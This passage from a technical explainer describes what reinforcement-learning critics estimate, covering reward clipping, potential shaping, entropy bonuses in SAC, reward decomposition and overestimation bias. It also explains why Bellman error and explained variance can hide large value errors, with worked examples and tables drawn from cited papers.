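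Combining values learned at many discounts is much easier than inverting them. Their weighted average is the value under the same weighted average of the discount curves, and the errors stay small. Fedus and colleagues used this to approximate hyperbolic discounting from a finite set of Q-functions. They tested it in a world with several paths, where longer paths gave more reward but each step carried an unknown risk of death. When the assumed distribution of risks was correct, the mean squared error of the path values was 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for a single discount. A single discount of 0.975 still gave the best path the highest value, although its estimates were poor.

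They then added outputs for many discounts to the Rainbow agent. An agent that acted on the hyperbolic average beat the original on 14 of 19 Atari games, with three runs per game. But an agent that learned all the values and acted on a single discount did about as well. The benefit seems to have come from learning the additional predictions rather than from acting on a different discount.

Animal brains may also use several horizons. Neuroscientists have long compared the activity of dopamine neurons to a TD error. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) found evidence in mice that different dopamine neurons discount the future at different rates. They propose this as a mechanism for the non-exponential discounting seen in humans and animals. A combination of many exponential curves can produce a hyperbolic one, as in the Atari agent. How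 the brain uses these signals in real decisions is still an open question, as Masset acknowledges in a news article from Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology.

*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* describes a similar spread across the rat striatum, a brain area that receives dopamine signals. Horizons are longest in the ventral part and shortest in the dorsolateral part.

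*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes another experiment, which estimated a discount directly from a neural circuit by stimulating the neurons thought to carry the value signal and recording the response of dopamine neurons. If the value stays constant at *V* and no reward arrives, the TD error is $\gamma V - V$, a steady negative number. During long trains of stimulation, the dopamine response did settle below zero. The size of its positive part relative to its negative part gave an estimate of $\gamma$ below 1.

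## Which rewards the critic was trained on

The rewards in a critic's training target often differ from the task's score, because training code commonly rescales the task's reward or adds extra rewards to guide learning or encourage exploration. You can find out which rewards a critic's estimates include by tracing the reward through the code, from the environment's output to the line that computes the target.

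### Clipping and normalisation

DQN, the agent that learned to play dozens of Atari games, used the same settings for every game, although the games award points on very different scales. It was therefore trained on rewards clipped to the range from −1 to 1. Atari scores are whole numbers, so every gain became +1 and every loss −1. The critic then estimates a discounted count of gains minus losses, however many points each was worth.

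Clipping rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose one route collects five items worth 10 points each and another collects a single item worth 200. The second route scores four times as much, but without discounting, a critic trained on clipped rewards gives the routes values of 5 and 1. Rescaling the estimates can't recover the points, because a value of 1 may stand for 10 points or for 200. Some later Atari agents, such as R2D2, don't clip rewards and instead compress the whole target with a function similar to a square root. Applying the inverse function to the estimate undoes the compression, though only approximately when returns are random.

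Normalisation is easier to reverse if you have the constants. Dividing every reward by a constant divides every value by that constant. Subtracting a constant $\mu$ from every reward lowers all values by $\mu/(1-\gamma)$ in a task that never ends, so the agent's choices stay the same. In a task with endings, the value of a state with *k* steps left falls by only $\mu(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. The best policy may then change, because the agent can change its total by finishing sooner or later.

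Many programs compute these constants from running statistics, which drift during training. In simulated robot-arm tasks, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, normalised the reward by its running average and standard deviation, then clipped the result to between −1 and 1. The original reward was 0 on steps when the arm had reached its goal and −1 on all others. The table shows what those two rewards become at two invented stages of training.

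| Share of steps at the goal so far | Running average | Standard deviation | Training reward away from the goal | Training reward at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.98 | 0.14 | −0.14 | 1 (7 before clipping) |
| 50% | −0.50 | 0.50 | −1 | 1 |

The discount in these runs was 0.98, which gives an effective horizon of 50 steps. An arm that never reaches the goal has a value of −50 under the original reward, about −7 at the first stage and −50 at the second. An arm that stays at the goal has a value of 0 under the original reward and +50 at both stages. Without the critic's saved statistics, its estimates can't be converted back into the task's reward.

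### Potential shaping

When rewards are rare, designers often add extra ones, such as a small reward for moving closer to the goal. A poorly chosen extra reward can change the best policy, for instance if the agent can collect it repeatedly by walking in circles. Potential shaping avoids this by adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of every step from *s* to *s'*, where the potential $\Phi$ is a function of the state that the designer picks.

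The effect on the critic follows from adding up these extra rewards along an episode:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, provided that $\Phi$ is zero in states that end the episode and bounded elsewhere. The sum is the same whatever the agent does, so

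$$V_{\text{shaped}}(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

These equations hold for the value of any fixed policy and for optimal values. All the actions in a state lose the same amount of value, so their ranking and their advantages don't change, but the ranking of states can change completely.

The short corridor, with a discount of 0.9, has values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in its three states. Suppose the designer sets the potential to 0, 1 and 2 to reward progress. An accurate critic then estimates 0.81, −0.1 and −1, with the lowest estimate in the state next to the reward. If the designer uses the true values as the potential, the critic's estimate is zero everywhere. In both cases, adding $\Phi$ back restores the task's values.

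This repair fails if the code leaves out the $\gamma$ and adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The same sum then leaves an extra term:

$$V_{\text{shaped}}(s_0) = V(s_0) - \Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s_1) + \gamma\Phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_3) + \dots\big]$$

In effect the agent earns $(1-\gamma)\Phi$ in every later state, and it can gain by lingering where the potential is high.

### The entropy bonus

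Many algorithms reward the agent for keeping its choices random, which helps it explore. They measure randomness by the policy's entropy, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln\pi(a \mid s)$. With two actions, the entropy ranges from 0, when the policy always picks the same one, to 0.69, when it picks each half the time. The two-door policy, which opens the rewarded door 81% of the time, has an entropy of 0.49.

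*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced SAC, trains the policy to maximise expected return and expected entropy together. A coefficient $\alpha$, the temperature, sets how much a unit of entropy is worth in reward. The resulting soft values obey two equations:

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$$

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{\text{soft}}(s')$$

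V includes the entropy bonus for the current state, but Q does not, because Q takes the current action as given. The Q target includes the next state's bonus and the critic's estimate for that state, which already includes the bonuses after it, so bootstrapping carries every later bonus back to the current estimate. The soft value therefore equals the plain value of the same policy plus $\alpha$ times the discounted sum of the entropies along the trajectory.

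With $\alpha = 0.2$, the bonus in the state with the two doors is about 0.10, which raises the state's value from 0.81 to 0.91. The Q-values of the doors themselves stay at 1 and 0. For an empty step before the doors, with a discount of 0.9, the soft Q-value is 0.82 and the plain one is 0.73. Kleuker and colleagues point out that the difference between soft Q and soft V no longer averages to zero over the policy's choices, so they compute advantages by subtracting the policy's average Q-value instead.

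The bonuses can outweigh the task's reward. An agent that picks among four actions at random forever and never gets any task reward has a soft value of about 28 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. A soft value can also exceed the best possible return. No policy can average more than 1 at the doors, but at $\alpha = 0.69$ the policy with the highest soft value opens the paying door 81% of the time and has a soft value of 1.15.

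With continuous actions, a narrow distribution has negative entropy, so the entropy bonus becomes a penalty. SAC usually adjusts $\alpha$ automatically to keep the entropy near a target. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with a two-legged walking robot, the target was about −1.6 per action dimension, so a trained agent at its target received a small penalty on every step.

PPO and A3C (an earlier relative of A2C) usually put the entropy only in the actor's loss. There it encourages randomness in the current state, but the critic's target contains no entropy, so the critic estimates the plain value of a policy that the entropy term has made more random. Yu and colleagues call the term in the actor's loss an entropy cost and the one in the critic's target an entropy reward. Only the entropy reward distinguishes between the actions in a state, because it favours those that lead to states where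 the agent will later act randomly.

A critic trained with the bonus has the logarithm of an action's probability in its target. Multi-step targets can include the bonus at every step or only at the last. Kleuker and colleagues included it at every step, but report that Kozuno and colleagues found the bonuses at intermediate steps destabilising and kept only the final one.

### When never finishing pays

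Yu and colleagues isolated the effect of the entropy bonus in the critic's target by comparing three algorithms that differ only in how they treat it. Ordinary SAC includes the bonus. SACLite removes it from the target but keeps it in the actor's loss. SACZero keeps it in the target but subtracts its moving average, so that the bonus stays near zero on average.

The simplest test, SimpleChain, is a row of five nodes. The agent starts at the left end and gets a reward of −0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes with a reward of 0. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and values below 0.8 move it left while the rest move it right. A policy that spreads its actions evenly over this range has an entropy of about 0.7, so with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2 the entropy bonus is about 0.14 per step. The net reward is then +0.09 per step, so the agent does better by never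 finishing.

A policy that always goes left and spreads its actions evenly below 0.8 gets an entropy bonus of about 0.12 per step, which makes its net reward about +0.07. At the experiment's discount of 0.99, following this policy forever has a value of about +7 with the bonus and −5 without it. An agent that reliably goes right must keep its actions within a range only 0.2 wide, where the entropy is −1.6 and the bonus becomes a penalty of 0.32 per step.

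SAC with a fixed $\alpha$ made hardly any progress, and its value estimates kept rising during training. With an automatically tuned $\alpha$, SAC eventually finished every time but needed more experience, and its estimates were far too high before falling to the correct level. SACLite and SACZero learned well, and their estimates tracked the task's actual returns.

This happens because the episode ends, after which the value is zero and no more bonuses arrive. Yu and colleagues call the effect reward inflation and note that any bonus the algorithm itself adds could produce it. When they changed the chain so that reaching the right end no longer finished the episode, all three algorithms did equally well. SAC's estimates still fluctuated with the bonus, so its good performance there was little evidence that they were plain returns.

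A simulated walking robot earned reward for moving forward, up to a total of 300, and lost 100 if it fell, which also ended the episode. After 2 million training steps, the SAC agent controlling it was doing the splits on the ground without moving forward. This posture kept the episode going to its limit of 1,600 steps, and the agent collected an entropy bonus on each one. The behaviour began soon after 1 million training steps. The bonuses had decayed by about 1.2 million, but the policy took much longer to recover.

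Inflation doesn't explain all the harm. SACZero learned less well than SACLite on a version of the walking task with obstacles. SAC also did much worse than SACLite on two of the four robot-arm tasks, which have no endings. Yu and colleagues suggest that the critic's target shifts as the average bonus changes, and that even a bonus with an average of zero can obscure the task's reward by changing the relative weight of each step.

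The effect appeared on only some tasks. On four standard locomotion tasks, the three algorithms had nearly the same learning curves, except that SACZero did better than SAC on one. On eight other control tasks, SACLite was much better on three and about equal on the rest. In a small test, removing the bonus from the critic didn't make the policy fragile. When an obstacle absent from training blocked part of a navigation task, SACLite averaged 9.68 and SAC 9.46.

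### Later evidence on soft critics

A version of SAC for discrete actions performs poorly on Atari. Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, traced the problem to the entropy bonus in the critic. They removed it there, kept it in the actor's loss, and saw large gains across 20 games with five runs each. On a scale where 1 is human performance, the modified algorithm's typical score was 0.92, against 0.78 for DQN. They also found that taking the lower of two Q-values, which had earlier been blamed for making the estimates too low, did no harm once the bonus was removed.

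The bonus hurt performance mainly when $\alpha$ was tuned automatically. With a fixed $\alpha$ chosen separately for each game, the algorithm did well with or without the bonus in the critic. There is therefore no strong reason to expect a well-tuned soft critic to lead to poor play, but its estimates still include the bonuses.

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, show that the bonus can reverse the ranking of two states even when training runs to convergence. In their toy example, the agent chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a narrow band of actions pays 1 and every other action costs 20. In the bad state, every action costs 1. The action is again a number between −1 and 1, the paying band is 0.2 wide, and $\alpha$ is 1. Ignoring the discount, the best soft values are

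$$V_{\text{soft}}(\text{good}) \approx 1 + \ln 0.2 \approx -0.6, \qquad V_{\text{soft}}(\text{bad}) = -1 + \ln 2 \approx -0.3$$

Without the entropy term, the optimal values of the good and bad states are 1 and −1. The soft critic subtracts 1.6 from the good state's value because the agent must act precisely there, and adds 0.7 to the bad state's value because the agent's actions there make no difference. SAC learned to go to the bad state and PPO to the good one. Zhang and colleagues also trained a second critic alongside SAC's own, without the entropy term, and it gave higher values to the actions leading to the good state.

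They repeated this comparison on a simulated vehicle and a quadrotor, both of which need precise control at critical moments. SAC performed worse than PPO on both. In a state where the vehicle was leaving its path, the soft critic gave high values to a broad region of actions, and SAC steered further off course. The plain critic, trained on the same stored data, gave higher values only to a small region, which contained the correction that PPO had learned. SAC performed better when they switched it to the plain critic wherever the two critics disagreed strongly.

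SAC beat PPO in three other tasks, including the one-legged hopping robot. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the same distortion, which they say pushed the agent out of poor habits. The evidence for this benefit is weaker, because SAC and PPO differ in much more than the critic's bonus. When Yu and colleagues removed only the bonus, their curves for the hopping robot with and without it were very close.

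Two other papers favour keeping entropy out of the critic. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that when rewards had mixed signs, an entropy bonus worked better in the actor's loss than added to the reward. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) tried both, shifting the critic's bonus to be zero at the target entropy, and found the actor bonus easier to tune. Soft critics remain common, though. Kleuker and colleagues kept the bonus in all six critic designs they compared.

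### Novelty bonuses

Other exploration bonuses reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Random network distillation (Burda et al., 2018) trains one network to predict the output of another, whose random weights never change, on the observations the agent encounters. The prediction error is larger for new observations than for familiar ones, so it can serve as the bonus.

A critic trained on the sum of the task's reward and a prediction-error bonus gives high values both to states that lead to points and to states that lead somewhere unfamiliar. The bonus shrinks as the predictor improves, so a high estimate may reflect how unfamiliar a region was thousands of updates ago.

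Random network distillation gives the critic two outputs, called value heads, one for the value of the task's reward and one for the value of the bonus. The actor trains on a combination of both. The heads can use different discounts and treat the end of an episode differently. The task head's estimate includes reward only up to the end of the episode, while the bonus head's can include novelty in later episodes, so that the agent isn't deterred from risky places by the loss of all future bonuses. A reader interested in the score can ignore the bonus head, but the task head still estimates value under a policy that spends some of its time looking for novelty.

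Never Give Up, an agent that Badia and colleagues published in 2020, instead trains one network on a family of policies that weight the bonus differently. The network takes the weight as an input, and its estimates exclude the bonus only for the policy whose weight is zero. Its successor, Agent57, separates the two rewards again for the other policies, with one network for the task's reward and another for the bonus.

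### Subtracting a bonus from a finished critic

When a critic has only one output, you can still separate a bonus from the task's reward, because the values of a fixed policy add up across rewards, as they did at the two doors. Write the training reward as the task's reward $r_{\text{task}}$ plus a bonus *b*. The matrix formula for the policy's values then splits in two:

$$(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}(r_{\text{task}} + b) = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r_{\text{task}} + (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}b$$

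The same inverse matrix multiplies every reward term, so you can freeze the actor, run it in the environment, train a second critic on the bonus alone, and subtract its estimates from the original critic's. The second critic must use the same discount and the same rule for episode endings. In the two-door example, the second critic should learn 0.10, and subtracting that from the soft value of 0.91 gives the plain value of 0.81.

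Subtracting the bonus's estimated value magnifies relative error when the bonus is the larger part of the original estimate. If the original estimate is 28.5 and the bonus accounts for 27.7 of it, a 2% error in the second critic is 0.55, which is more than half of the remaining 0.8. In that case, training the second critic directly on the task's reward is safer. If you train one critic on the bonus and another on the task's reward, their estimates should add up to the original, and any gap measures the combined error of the three critics.

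Potential shaping doesn't require the second critic. The shaping rewards have the value $-\Phi(s)$ under every policy, so the designer, who chose $\Phi$, can subtract that value directly.

Optimal values don't add up in this way, as in the two-door example, so the same subtraction can fail for a Q-learning critic. Suppose an agent can either finish, for a task reward of 1 and no bonus, or explore, for a bonus of 0.6 and no task reward. Either choice ends the episode.

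| | Finish | Explore | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bonus | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The two optimal values add up to 1.6, but the agent can't take both actions, so the optimal value of the combined reward is 1. A Q-learning critic trained on the bonus alone would learn 0.6. Subtracting that from the combined critic's 1 leaves 0.4, which isn't the value of the task's reward under any sensible policy. For the subtraction to work, the bonus critic has to evaluate the same policy as the combined critic. That policy finishes and never gets the bonus, so its bonus value is 0 and the subtraction gives 1, the correct value of the task's reward.

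### Critics with one output per reward

If the designer knows in advance that the individual rewards matter, the critic can learn a separate value for each. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues gave the critic one Q-function for each type of reward, so that a person could see which expected rewards led the agent to prefer an action. They compared three training methods, which differ in the next action that each Q-function's target assumes.

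An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), computes each component's target using that component's own best next action. Each component therefore learns the optimal value for its own reward, and their sum overestimates the optimal value for the total reward, as in the table above. A SARSA version learns components that are correct for the exploring policy but not for the greedy policy that people usually run afterwards. The third method, drQ, finds the action with the highest total value and uses it in every component's target. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, with a table of values, drQ's components converge to the correct values for the optimal policy.

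They tested neural versions in a small grid with cliffs, monsters, gold worth 10 and a treasure worth 15 that ends the episode. Directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into the wall until the episode ran out. With a discount of 0.99, waiting one step lowers the treasure component's value by only 0.15. The gold component's value for hitting the wall was computed as if the agent would then go and fetch gold, and it was greater than 0.15. The same was true at every step, so the agent collected neither. The components of the other two methods ended up close to the true values for their policies.

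A good score doesn't show that the components are right. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used HRA components to explain decisions after checking, in a driving environment, that HRA learned about as well as an agent without decomposition. This check doesn't test whether each component predicts the reward the agent will collect, which could be tested by comparing the component with the average discounted reward of its own type.

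Correct components make it possible to break down the preference for one action over another. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two reward types, Gopher and Ground:

| Action | Gopher | Ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Left and fire | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

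The critic rates moving left higher because of the Gopher reward, despite a small disadvantage on Ground. With many reward types, the full list of advantages and disadvantages gets long, so Juozapaitis and colleagues report only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here that set contains only Gopher.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to actor-critic algorithms. The critic in SAC-D, their version of SAC, has one output for each part of the task's reward and another for the entropy bonus, so the bonus doesn't have to be subtracted later. The printed algorithm has a sign error. The reward for the entropy output lacks the minus sign that the bonus has in the paper's description of SAC.

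SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to counter overestimation. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component can make the total too low. If one critic has components of 3 and 1 and the other has 1 and 3, both totals are 4, but the component-wise minimums add up to 2. SAC-D instead takes all the components from the critic with the lower total. With this change and a method for balancing the components' training signals, it slightly outperformed SAC over eight benchmark tasks, while the naive version did clearly worse.

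MacGlashan and colleagues also measured how much each component affects the agent's decisions by removing that component from the total and checking how far the preferred action moved. A component can make up a large part of the value but have almost no influence if the agent will receive about the same amount of that reward whatever it does.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) further divides each component into the amounts expected at each future step. For the long corridor, such a critic would predict a reward of 1 on the 22nd step and nothing before it, whereas the ordinary critic outputs only 0.81.

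## How far the estimate is from the true value

Once you know which policy, discount, rewards and episode endings a critic's estimates assume, you can measure how far those estimates are from the true values. This takes a lot of computing, so engineers often rely on signs that take less, such as a low training loss, although these can look good even when the critic is badly wrong.

### Checking a critic against real returns

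Comparing estimates with average returns takes five steps.

1. Freeze the critic and the policy that its training target assumes, including the policy's random choices.
2. Sample states from fresh play.
3. From each state, run the policy *K* times, with new random choices each time.
4. Add up the rewards of each run with the training discount, and include every bonus, rescaling and time-limit rule that the training target used.
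5. Average the *K* returns, subtract the average from the critic's estimate, and compare these gaps between groups of states.

The average of *K* returns is also an estimate. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the returns divided by $\sqrt{K}$. If the returns from a state have a standard deviation of 10 and *K* is 100, the standard error is $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$. If the critic estimates 52 and the runs average 50, the difference is two standard errors, which is only modest evidence that the critic is wrong. Halving the standard error would take 400 runs.

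This noise also inflates squared errors. In the same example, even a perfect critic would have an average squared gap of 1. Reporting the critic's own error therefore requires subtracting the squared spread divided by *K* from the average squared gap.

Spreading the runs over many states, even with only one run from each, is best for estimating the average gap over a group of states. Measuring the error in particular states takes many runs from each of them. States from the same episode share most of their later rewards, so a thousand states from one episode provide much less evidence than a thousand from different episodes.

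Restarting from a chosen state requires a simulator that can restore it. This is easy for a language model, because the state is the text so far. If you can't restore the state, you can still record the one return that followed each visited state, then compare the average return with the average estimate over groups of states. In a task that never ends, you can stop each run once the discount has made later rewards negligible. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004. Using the critic's own estimate for the rewards after the cutoff would put its error on both sides of the comparison.

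Averaging the gap within groups of states matters because an overall average can hide large errors. A critic that is 5 too high early in episodes and 5 too low late in them has an average gap of zero. Useful groupings include the number of steps left, the kind of situation and the size of the estimate. Grouping by size needs care because the states with the highest estimates include many where the error happens to be positive. Their returns therefore tend to fall short of the estimates even if the critic's errors average zero overall. The same selection effect pushes estimates up during training.

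### Why maximising inflates values

A Q-learning target takes the highest of several estimates. Even if the errors in those estimates average zero, the highest estimate tends to be one with a positive error. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) identified this as a main cause of failures when people combined Q-learning with neural networks and similar methods.

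Suppose that every state has four actions with exactly the same true value, and that the critic's errors for them are independent and normally distributed with a spread of 0.1. The highest of the four estimates is then about 0.103 above the true value on average. The target multiplies this excess by $\gamma$, and the next backup (the next application of the update) adds a fresh 0.103 to the bias it inherits. The bias *b* settles where

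$$b = 0.99\,(b + 0.103), \qquad b = \frac{0.99 \times 0.103}{0.01} \approx 10.2$$

An error of 0.1 in single estimates has become a bias about a hundred times as large.

The bias is smaller when the actions differ in value. If the best action's value is 0.5 higher than those of the other three, the errors almost never change which estimate is highest, so taking the maximum adds almost no bias. Thrun and Schwartz expected overestimation to be worse in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in board games, where few moves are good.

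When *n* actions have equal value and the errors are spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, overestimation raises each target by $\gamma m$ on average, where $m = \varepsilon\frac{n-1}{n+1}$. Even this can keep the agent from finding its way to a goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any reward. The state one move from the goal has a value of 1, and the state before it has a value of $\gamma$. With overestimation, the earlier state's estimate becomes $\gamma(1+m)$. If that is more than 1, the earlier state looks better than the one next to the goal. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, this happens at any discount above about 0.94.

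Their experiments with a simulated robot agreed with this analysis. The robot had five actions and had to reach a goal past an obstacle. Learning failed completely at a discount of 0.98. With one type of network, the estimates often exceeded the correct values by 10 or more, although no return could be higher than 1.

More than twenty years later, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that overestimation does not require independent errors. If *n* actions in a state have equal true values, and the errors in their estimates average zero but have a mean square of *C*, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(n-1)}$. With four actions and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, it is too high by at least 0.058.

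They also compared DQN's estimates with real returns on six Atari games, with six training runs per game. They averaged the estimates over 125,000 steps of play, then ran the best learned policies and averaged the discounted return from every state visited. The estimates consistently ended far above the returns. In two games the excess was so large that they plotted it on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began. The games were deterministic, so randomness in the environment can't explain the result.

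With continuous actions, training the actor has much the same effect as taking a maximum. The actor moves towards actions that the critic overrates, and the next target includes the critic's errors on those actions. This explains the clear overestimate in DDPG that the TD3 paper reported. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe the process as a self-reinforcing loop, in which early errors influence the policy's choices and those choices raise the estimates further.

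### Two critics against one bias

The upward bias arises because the same set of estimates both chooses the action and supplies its value. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed learning two sets, one to choose the action and the other to value it. With four equal actions, the second set's errors are independent of the choice, so they average zero.

Choosing an action with one set of estimates and valuing it with a second set can underestimate the optimal value when the actions differ in value. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.9, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first set picks the worse action about 24% of the time, so the second set returns 0.976 on average. Taking the maximum of a single set gives about 1.02 on average. The true optimal value is 1, so the two errors are about the same size in opposite directions. However, 0.976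 is the correct expected value for an agent that acts on the first set's noisy estimates.

Double DQN applies the idea with almost no extra computation. The current network chooses the action, and the target network, the older copy that DQN already keeps, estimates its value. Because the target network is a copy, the two share some of their errors. In van Hasselt and colleagues' Atari experiments, Double DQN's estimates were still much closer to the returns than DQN's, and its scores were higher on several games.

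As Hwang and Hong (2025) recount in *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods*, this was not enough for continuous control because the policy in actor-critic methods changes slowly, which leaves the current and older networks too much alike. TD3's target therefore uses the lower of two critics' estimates. The lower of two independent zero-mean errors is negative on average, so this method can push values down.

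The table works out the bias for the four equal actions, with all errors independent and of spread 0.1.

| How the target gets the next value | Average error per backup, before discounting | Bias it settles at, discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| One critic chooses and values | +0.103 | +10.2 |
| One critic chooses, another values | 0 | 0 |
| One critic chooses, the lower of two estimates counts | −0.013 | −1.3 |
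| The choice ignores the errors, the lower of two estimates counts | −0.056 | −5.6 |

The last two rows show that the bias of a TD3 critic depends on how strongly its actor exploits the critic's errors. An actor that exploits them adds upward bias, which the minimum then cancels. An actor that moves slowly or is held fixed adds little, so the minimum pulls the estimates down. Real critics train on the same targets and data, so their errors are partly shared and the minimum has a smaller effect than in the table.

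Underestimation often harms training less than overestimation does. An actor shifts towards actions that the critic overrates and away from those it underrates, so the errors on underrated actions enter few later targets. However, for someone reading the estimates, an error of −5.6 is as misleading as one of +5.6.

Recent methods try to set the amount of pessimism more precisely. Hwang and Hong mix the ordinary target with a low expectile of the Q-values, using a weight the designer picks to control how pessimistic the mixture is. Özalp (*Stochastic Actor-Critic*, 2026) attributes overestimation to noise in the one-step target and proves a limit on how much overestimation each backup can add. The limit grows with the variance of the next state's estimates and shrinks when the actor exploits the critic less fully. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of the estimated spread from each target,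 so it needs only one critic.

Too much pessimism is also harmful. Gao and colleagues argue that it can reverse the order of two actions, but their numerical example doesn't support this. The actions are worth 1 and 2, the errors are 0.01 and 0.1, and the penalties are 0.01 and 0.5. Adding the errors and subtracting the penalties gives estimates of 1.0 and 1.6, so the better action still ranks first. The order would reverse only if the second penalty were more than 1.1.

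All these corrections affect the estimates, and the size of the effect depends on settings that differ between runs. For example, Omura and colleagues' 2025 measurements showed that the gap between estimates and returns grew with the expectile setting. So you can't assume that a critic's estimates are too high because it uses Q-learning, or accurate because it uses two networks.

### A small Bellman error can hide a large value error

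The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, which is the estimate for a state and action minus the expected sum of the reward and the discounted next estimate. If it is zero everywhere, the critic is exactly right. Computing it doesn't require long runs, so it is a tempting substitute for checking the estimate against returns.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show how little its size reveals. Write $\Delta$ for the value error, the estimate minus the true value. The true values cancel out of the Bellman equation, so the Bellman error is

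$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

Errors that neighbouring states share nearly cancel. For example, two states might lead to each other forever, with one action each and a discount of 0.99.

| Value error in the first state | Value error in the second state | Size of the Bellman error in each state |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | 0.1 |
| +10 | −10 | 19.9 |
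| +0.05 | −0.05 | about 0.1 |

The critics in the first and last rows have about the same Bellman error, but the first is 200 times further from the true values. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that these two cases are the extremes. If the average size of the Bellman error is 1 over the states the policy visits, the average value error can be anywhere between about 0.5 and 100 at this discount. The settled bias of 10.2 in the four-action example would have a Bellman error of 0.1.

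Bellman error is an even less reliable guide to value error when data is missing. In an example from the same paper, one state leads to another, all rewards and true values are zero, and the dataset contains only the step from the first state to the second. With a discount of 0.99, a critic that estimates 50 for the first state and 50.5 for the second satisfies the Bellman equation on this data, up to rounding. So does a critic with any other estimate for the first state, if its estimate for the second is scaled to match. A critic that estimates 0 and −50.5 has a Bellman error of about 50, although its estimate for the first state is correct.

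Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots. They collected data from a trained TD3 agent with different amounts of added noise, then trained critics to evaluate the original agent. One method adjusted both sides of the equation to minimise the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, held the next estimate fixed while it adjusted the current one, as most modern algorithms do. The table gives some of the results, with the Bellman error as a mean square and the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

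| Robot and data | Direct minimisation: Bellman error | Direct minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, no noise | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, most noise | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, no noise | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, most noise | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

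On the noisiest Humanoid data, direct minimisation of the Bellman error made that error tiny but gave a value error of 63%. The other method had a value error of 10%, even though its Bellman error was thousands of times larger. Direct minimisation could lower the Bellman error by changing the estimate of the next value, which the data barely constrained.

The Bellman error can still be useful. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, it correlated strongly with the value error among critics trained by the same algorithm, when measured on data from the evaluated policy, probably because such critics are wrong in similar ways. That paper studies critics of a fixed policy. For choosing the best of several policies from logged data, *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023) proposes a modified method, Supervised Bellman Validation, in response to the common belief that Bellman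 errors don't work for this task.

The simulated robots were deterministic, which made the Bellman error easy to compute. In a random environment, the average squared TD error also includes the variance from random outcomes. On the icy step from the first section, the exact estimate of 0.81 gives a TD error of +0.19 after a success and −0.81 after a slip, so a perfect critic has an average squared TD error of 0.15.

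### Explained variance against the critic's own target

Training dashboards often show a critic's explained variance,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\text{target} - V)}{\text{Var}(\text{target})}$$

A score of 1 means that the estimates match the targets up to a constant, and a score of 0 means that they do no better than a constant guess. Adding a constant doesn't change a variance, so a critic that is 5 too high everywhere can still score 1.

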